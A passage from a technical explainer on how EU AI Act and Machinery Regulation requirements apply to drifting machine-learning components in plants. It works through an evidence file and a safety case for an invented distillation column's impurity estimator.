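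Such a certificate can be valid for up to five years. If nobody recalibrated the thermometer on the invented column in that time, it would drift by 60 months × 0.1 degrees per month = 6 degrees, and the estimate would be 1.2 percentage points too low. The certificate shows that the design passed an assessment on a certain date, so evidence that the component is still accurate has to come from the plant.

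### Limits, accuracy and monitoring

The three articles of the AI Act most relevant to drift apply directly to high-risk systems in energy and water supply. For machinery, the delegated acts have to reflect these articles.

Article 13 covers the instructions that the provider, the company that supplies the system, gives to the organization using it. These instructions must state the accuracy users can expect, how the provider measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also give the system's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs. For the inspection camera described earlier, the instructions should give the accuracy in low sun as well as the overall average, because low sun is a foreseeable circumstance.

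Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life, but it sets no numbers. The more reasonable interpretation of "consistent" is that accuracy can change with the seasons but must stay at a level appropriate to the use, although a literal reading might rule out any seasonal change. The provider has to choose that level, defend it, and show how a drop below it will be detected. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. For systems that keep learning, it requires measures against feedback loops in which biased outputs become future inputs.

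Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. The Omnibus dropped an earlier idea of a compulsory template for this plan. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the requirements begin to apply to energy and water supply.

Providers rarely have the reference measurements, because the laboratory values, the maintenance log and the rejected parts are at the plant. A provider that receives only the model's inputs and outputs could miss a relation shift entirely. The contract between provider and plant should therefore specify which reference measurements the plant will take, how often, and when it will send them.

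The Machinery Regulation also sets relevant requirements that do not depend on the delegated acts. Where appropriate, control systems must withstand intended and unintended outside influences, such as low sun on a safety camera, without creating a hazard. Manufacturers must set the limits of each safety function in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase. Where applicable, users must be able to test the safety functions, and manufacturers must supply the equipment and procedures for doing so.

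A machine must be able to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. For self-evolving systems that operate with some autonomy, it must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep that data for one year. Both records are meant to demonstrate conformity if an authority asks.

One year of records is too short to separate seasonal error from ageing, so engineers should keep their own records of inputs, outputs and reference measurements for at least two years.

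The technical file for a machine can also include the source code of its safety software, if an authority needs it to check compliance. The Machinery Regulation defines source code as software written in a programming language that humans can understand. For a neural network, this would be a short program that multiplies and adds numbers. Whether the network recognizes a person depends almost entirely on its parameters, which nobody can review line by line. For autonomous or sensor-driven machines, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations, its data and how its makers tested it. An assessor will probably find that description more useful than the code.

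### When an update needs a new assessment

Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change after sale is a *substantial modification* only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and dealing with that risk requires additional protection. This protection must be either new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Any business that makes a substantial modification takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer and has to carry out the conformity assessment itself.

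Suppose a factory retrains a camera that detects people, without the manufacturer's involvement, and the new version misses more people when the sun is low. To make the machine safe again, the factory adds a light barrier and connects it to the safety control system. This is probably a substantial modification, which would make the factory responsible for the result. If restoring the old version solved the problem, the factory would need no new guard, and the retraining might not count as a substantial modification, even though the factory had run a less safe machine in the meantime.

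Drift fits the definition of a substantial modification even less. When a frozen model loses accuracy because the lighting has changed or a sensor has aged, nobody has modified the product. A plant that reassesses a component only after substantial modifications could let it deteriorate for years without review, so it also needs limits on measured error that trigger a review.

Under the AI Act's own definition, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. New guards are not a criterion. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

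Both laws therefore give providers a reason to plan changes early. A useful plan for the column would allow software to move the constant a₀ by at most 0.20 percentage points from its tested value, allow engineers to refit the slope only on samples from both seasons, and require a new version to pass the same tests in each season as the old one. "The model may be retrained as necessary" would be too vague, because an assessor could not tell which versions it allowed.

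### Standards and guidance beyond EU law

ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers the same subject as TR 5469 but, as a technical specification, can contain requirements. Following it would not by itself give a manufacturer the legal benefit of following a harmonized standard, because only standards that European bodies adopt at the Commission's request can be harmonized.

Plants outside the EU answer to other authorities, and some industries have their own guidance. The British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI in 2024. In December 2025, agencies from several countries issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. A plant that organizes its evidence by engineering question instead of by article number can rearrange it for any authority that asks.

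### The evidence file

To judge whether a component will remain safe, an assessor needs to know where it works, how well it works, what will change, who will notice and what happens then. The table lists what the file should contain to answer those questions. The table's third column uses the invented figures for the column in its second winter.

| Part of the file | What the assessor should be able to check | In the column |
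|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Where the component may run, including conditions that are not inputs | 88 to 96 °C, at summer pressure and at the tested winter pressure |
| Results by condition | Size and direction of the error, with the number of cases | On average correct in summer; 0.10 points too low in winter, from 27 samples |
| Assumed rates of change | How fast each part ages, and the reason for the figure | Thermometer drifts by 0.1 degrees a month |
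| Reference checks | What people compare with what, and how often | Laboratory sample every 8 hours; reference thermometer every month |
| Detector performance | Delay and false alarms for faults of a stated size | An error of 0.24 points found at the sixth sample |
| Change plan | Which changes are allowed, the tests they need and who approves them | a₀ within 0.20 points; approval by the process engineer |
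| Fallback tests | Proof that the fallback starts and that the crew can run it | Practice switch to laboratory samples and a target of 1.5 percent |
| Remaining unknowns | What nobody has tested, and how the plant limits the consequences | Other feeds, lower pressures, two thermometers drifting together |

An ordinary test report is most likely to omit the assumed rates of change. For mechanical parts, the Machinery Regulation's rules on machines breaking up already require manufacturers to name the parts that wear, the inspections they need and the criteria for replacing them. Regulators and assessors need the same information about a learned component's sensors, lamps and lenses, and about the fitted relation itself.

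A drift rate should come with its source and a check that could prove it wrong. If the figure of 0.1 degrees a month came from one thermometer over one year, another thermometer might drift twice as fast. Monthly checks would show this at the first or second visit. The fitted relation may have no drift rate, because a new raw material changes it all at once. The file should then list the events that require new samples before anyone relies on the estimate.

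Results for each condition need to include the versions and dates of everything involved. A test of the model with a newly calibrated thermometer is weak evidence of how the same model performs with a thermometer that has gone two years without calibration. If software was correcting a₀ during the test, the assessor also needs to know the value of a₀.

To show that its detectors work, the plant can add artificial faults to old records, as described earlier, and report how long each took to find. Stating that it monitors for drift is not evidence. For the invented column, the plant would report that a second thermometer reveals the slow drift after about 1.2 months and the laboratory samples after about 3.5. It should also report which errors each detector cannot find. The second thermometer, for example, cannot detect the pressure error.

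Fallback tests should include people. It is easy to show that software sends a message when the temperature leaves the range, but the tests should also check whether the night shift knows how to run the column on laboratory samples. A crew that last practised three years ago may need longer than the time assumed in the file.

Plant staff will be least keen to write the list of unknowns, since it may look like an admission of poor work, but an assessor should be more worried by an empty list. No plant has tested every combination of conditions, so a file without unknowns suggests that nobody looked for them. Each entry needs to state what the plant will do, such as switch to the fallback whenever a new feed arrives, so that the list does more than record what may go wrong.

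The amount of evidence for a component should grow with the harm that a wrong output could cause and with how much the plant relies on that output alone. For a sorting camera whose mistakes only waste parts, a few pages may be enough.

### A safety case for one claim

Assessors also need to be shown why the evidence in the file is sufficient. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by that evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. It starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on something an assessor can check. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides engineers in building this argument for a machine-learning component, covering its safety requirements, data, training and use in the wider system.

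Suppose that 2.0 percent impurity is a safety limit for the invented column and no longer just a quality limit, perhaps because dirtier product could react dangerously in a storage tank. The estimator is the frozen version without pressure correction. The engineers propose an alarm at an estimate of 1.8 percent, and make this claim:

> Within the operating envelope, systematic errors cannot keep the estimate below 1.8 percent when the true impurity is 2.0 percent.

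Two systematic errors matter. The engineers say that the thermometer never reads more than 0.3 degrees too low, which lowers the estimate by at most

0.20 × 0.3 = 0.06 percentage points

Winter pressure lowers the estimate by another 0.10 percentage points, for a total of 0.16. At a true impurity of 2.0 percent, the estimate is therefore at least 1.84 percent, and the alarm sounds.

The figure of 0.3 degrees needs an argument of its own. Each month a technician compares the thermometer with a reference and recalibrates it if the two differ by more than 0.1 degrees. The reference itself may be wrong by 0.1, and the thermometer may drift by another 0.1 before the next visit:

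0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 degrees

If the technician came only every three months, the total would be 0.5 degrees, or 0.10 points. The systematic error would then be 0.20 points, which is the entire margin. A missed calibration visit therefore affects the safety case, and the plant should respond to it, for instance by lowering the alarm limit until the visit takes place.

The winter error of 0.10 points, based on 27 samples, is uncertain by about ±0.04 points. If it were 0.14, the total error would be 0.20 points and the estimate at the limit would be exactly 1.80 percent, so the claim would only just hold. Collecting four times as many samples would take 36 days and halve the uncertainty. The winter error calculated from the known effect of pressure on the boiling point is also 0.10 points, which makes an error of 0.14 less likely.

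The claim covers only systematic errors. Individual estimates also scatter, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. Some of that scatter may come from the laboratory, but it is safer to assume that all of it comes from the estimate. If the scatter is normally distributed and the systematic error is at its worst case of 0.16 points, the chance that a single estimate stays below the alarm limit is as follows.

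| True impurity | Missed with an alarm at 1.8 percent | Missed with an alarm at 1.6 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 34% | 0.8% |
| 2.1% | 8% | 0.03% |
| 2.2% | 0.8% | Less than 0.001% |

An alarm at 1.8 percent would therefore miss about a third of cases exactly at the limit. Someone who read only "the alarm covers the worst-case error" might believe that it missed none. Averaging several estimates would help less than expected, because successive errors are often not independent.

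Lowering the alarm threshold to 1.6 percent solves most of this but causes more false alarms. In summer, with an accurate thermometer, product with 1.5 percent impurity would set off the alarm in about 16 percent of independent estimates. To reduce false alarms to about 1 in 700, the plant would have to aim for 1.3 percent impurity and pay for the extra energy. With the threshold at 1.8 percent, a target of 1.5 percent would achieve the same rate. Both targets are well below the 1.9 percent that operators use when only product quality is at stake.

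If the danger were serious, neither alarm would be adequate alone. As the earlier calculation for rare failures shows, three samples a day are too few to prove a very low failure rate. The plant would need independent protection, such as a composition analyser in the line to the storage tank. The estimator would then only have to make dangerous situations uncommon.

### Looking for reasons why the claim is false

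Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. The claim for the column is open to this criticism because the engineers started from a limit of 1.8 percent, found two errors that added up to less than the margin, and stopped looking for others.

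The argument is still useful despite this criticism, because an assessor could not otherwise see that the margin depends on monthly calibration or that it does not cover scatter. But given the criticism, someone who did not write the argument should try to refute it, with enough time and access to the plant to do so properly. The engineers can also set the pass limits before they see the test results, and report every test they ran, including those that failed.

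A reviewer might start with the conditions the claim depends on. It holds only for the tested pressures, and a colder January could bring pressures outside that range. It also holds only if nobody adjusts the formula. If software had lowered a₀ by 0.05 points after a few low laboratory values, the estimate at the limit could be 1.79 percent and the alarm would not sound. The change plan allows a correction of up to 0.20 points, which was reasonable when 2.0 percent was a quality limit. For the safety claim to hold, the plan has to forbid downward corrections or the alarm threshold has to drop by the same amount.

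Changes in the feed are harder to deal with. Suppose a new supplier's material contains a substance that makes the mixture boil another 0.5 degrees lower. The systematic error grows from 0.16 to 0.26 points, and at a true impurity of 2.0 percent the estimate may be only 1.74. Both thermometers read correctly, the pressure is normal, and the temperature is well inside the envelope.

Laboratory samples would reveal the change, but not immediately. If the CUSUM detector already allows for the known winter error, each sample of the new feed adds 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 points to its total. Ignoring scatter, the total reaches the alarm threshold of 1.0 after 20 samples, or almost a week. An assessor who did this calculation could accept the claim for the present feed and require the plant to run on laboratory samples, with the 1.5 percent target, from the day any new feed arrives until the engineers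 have measured its effect.
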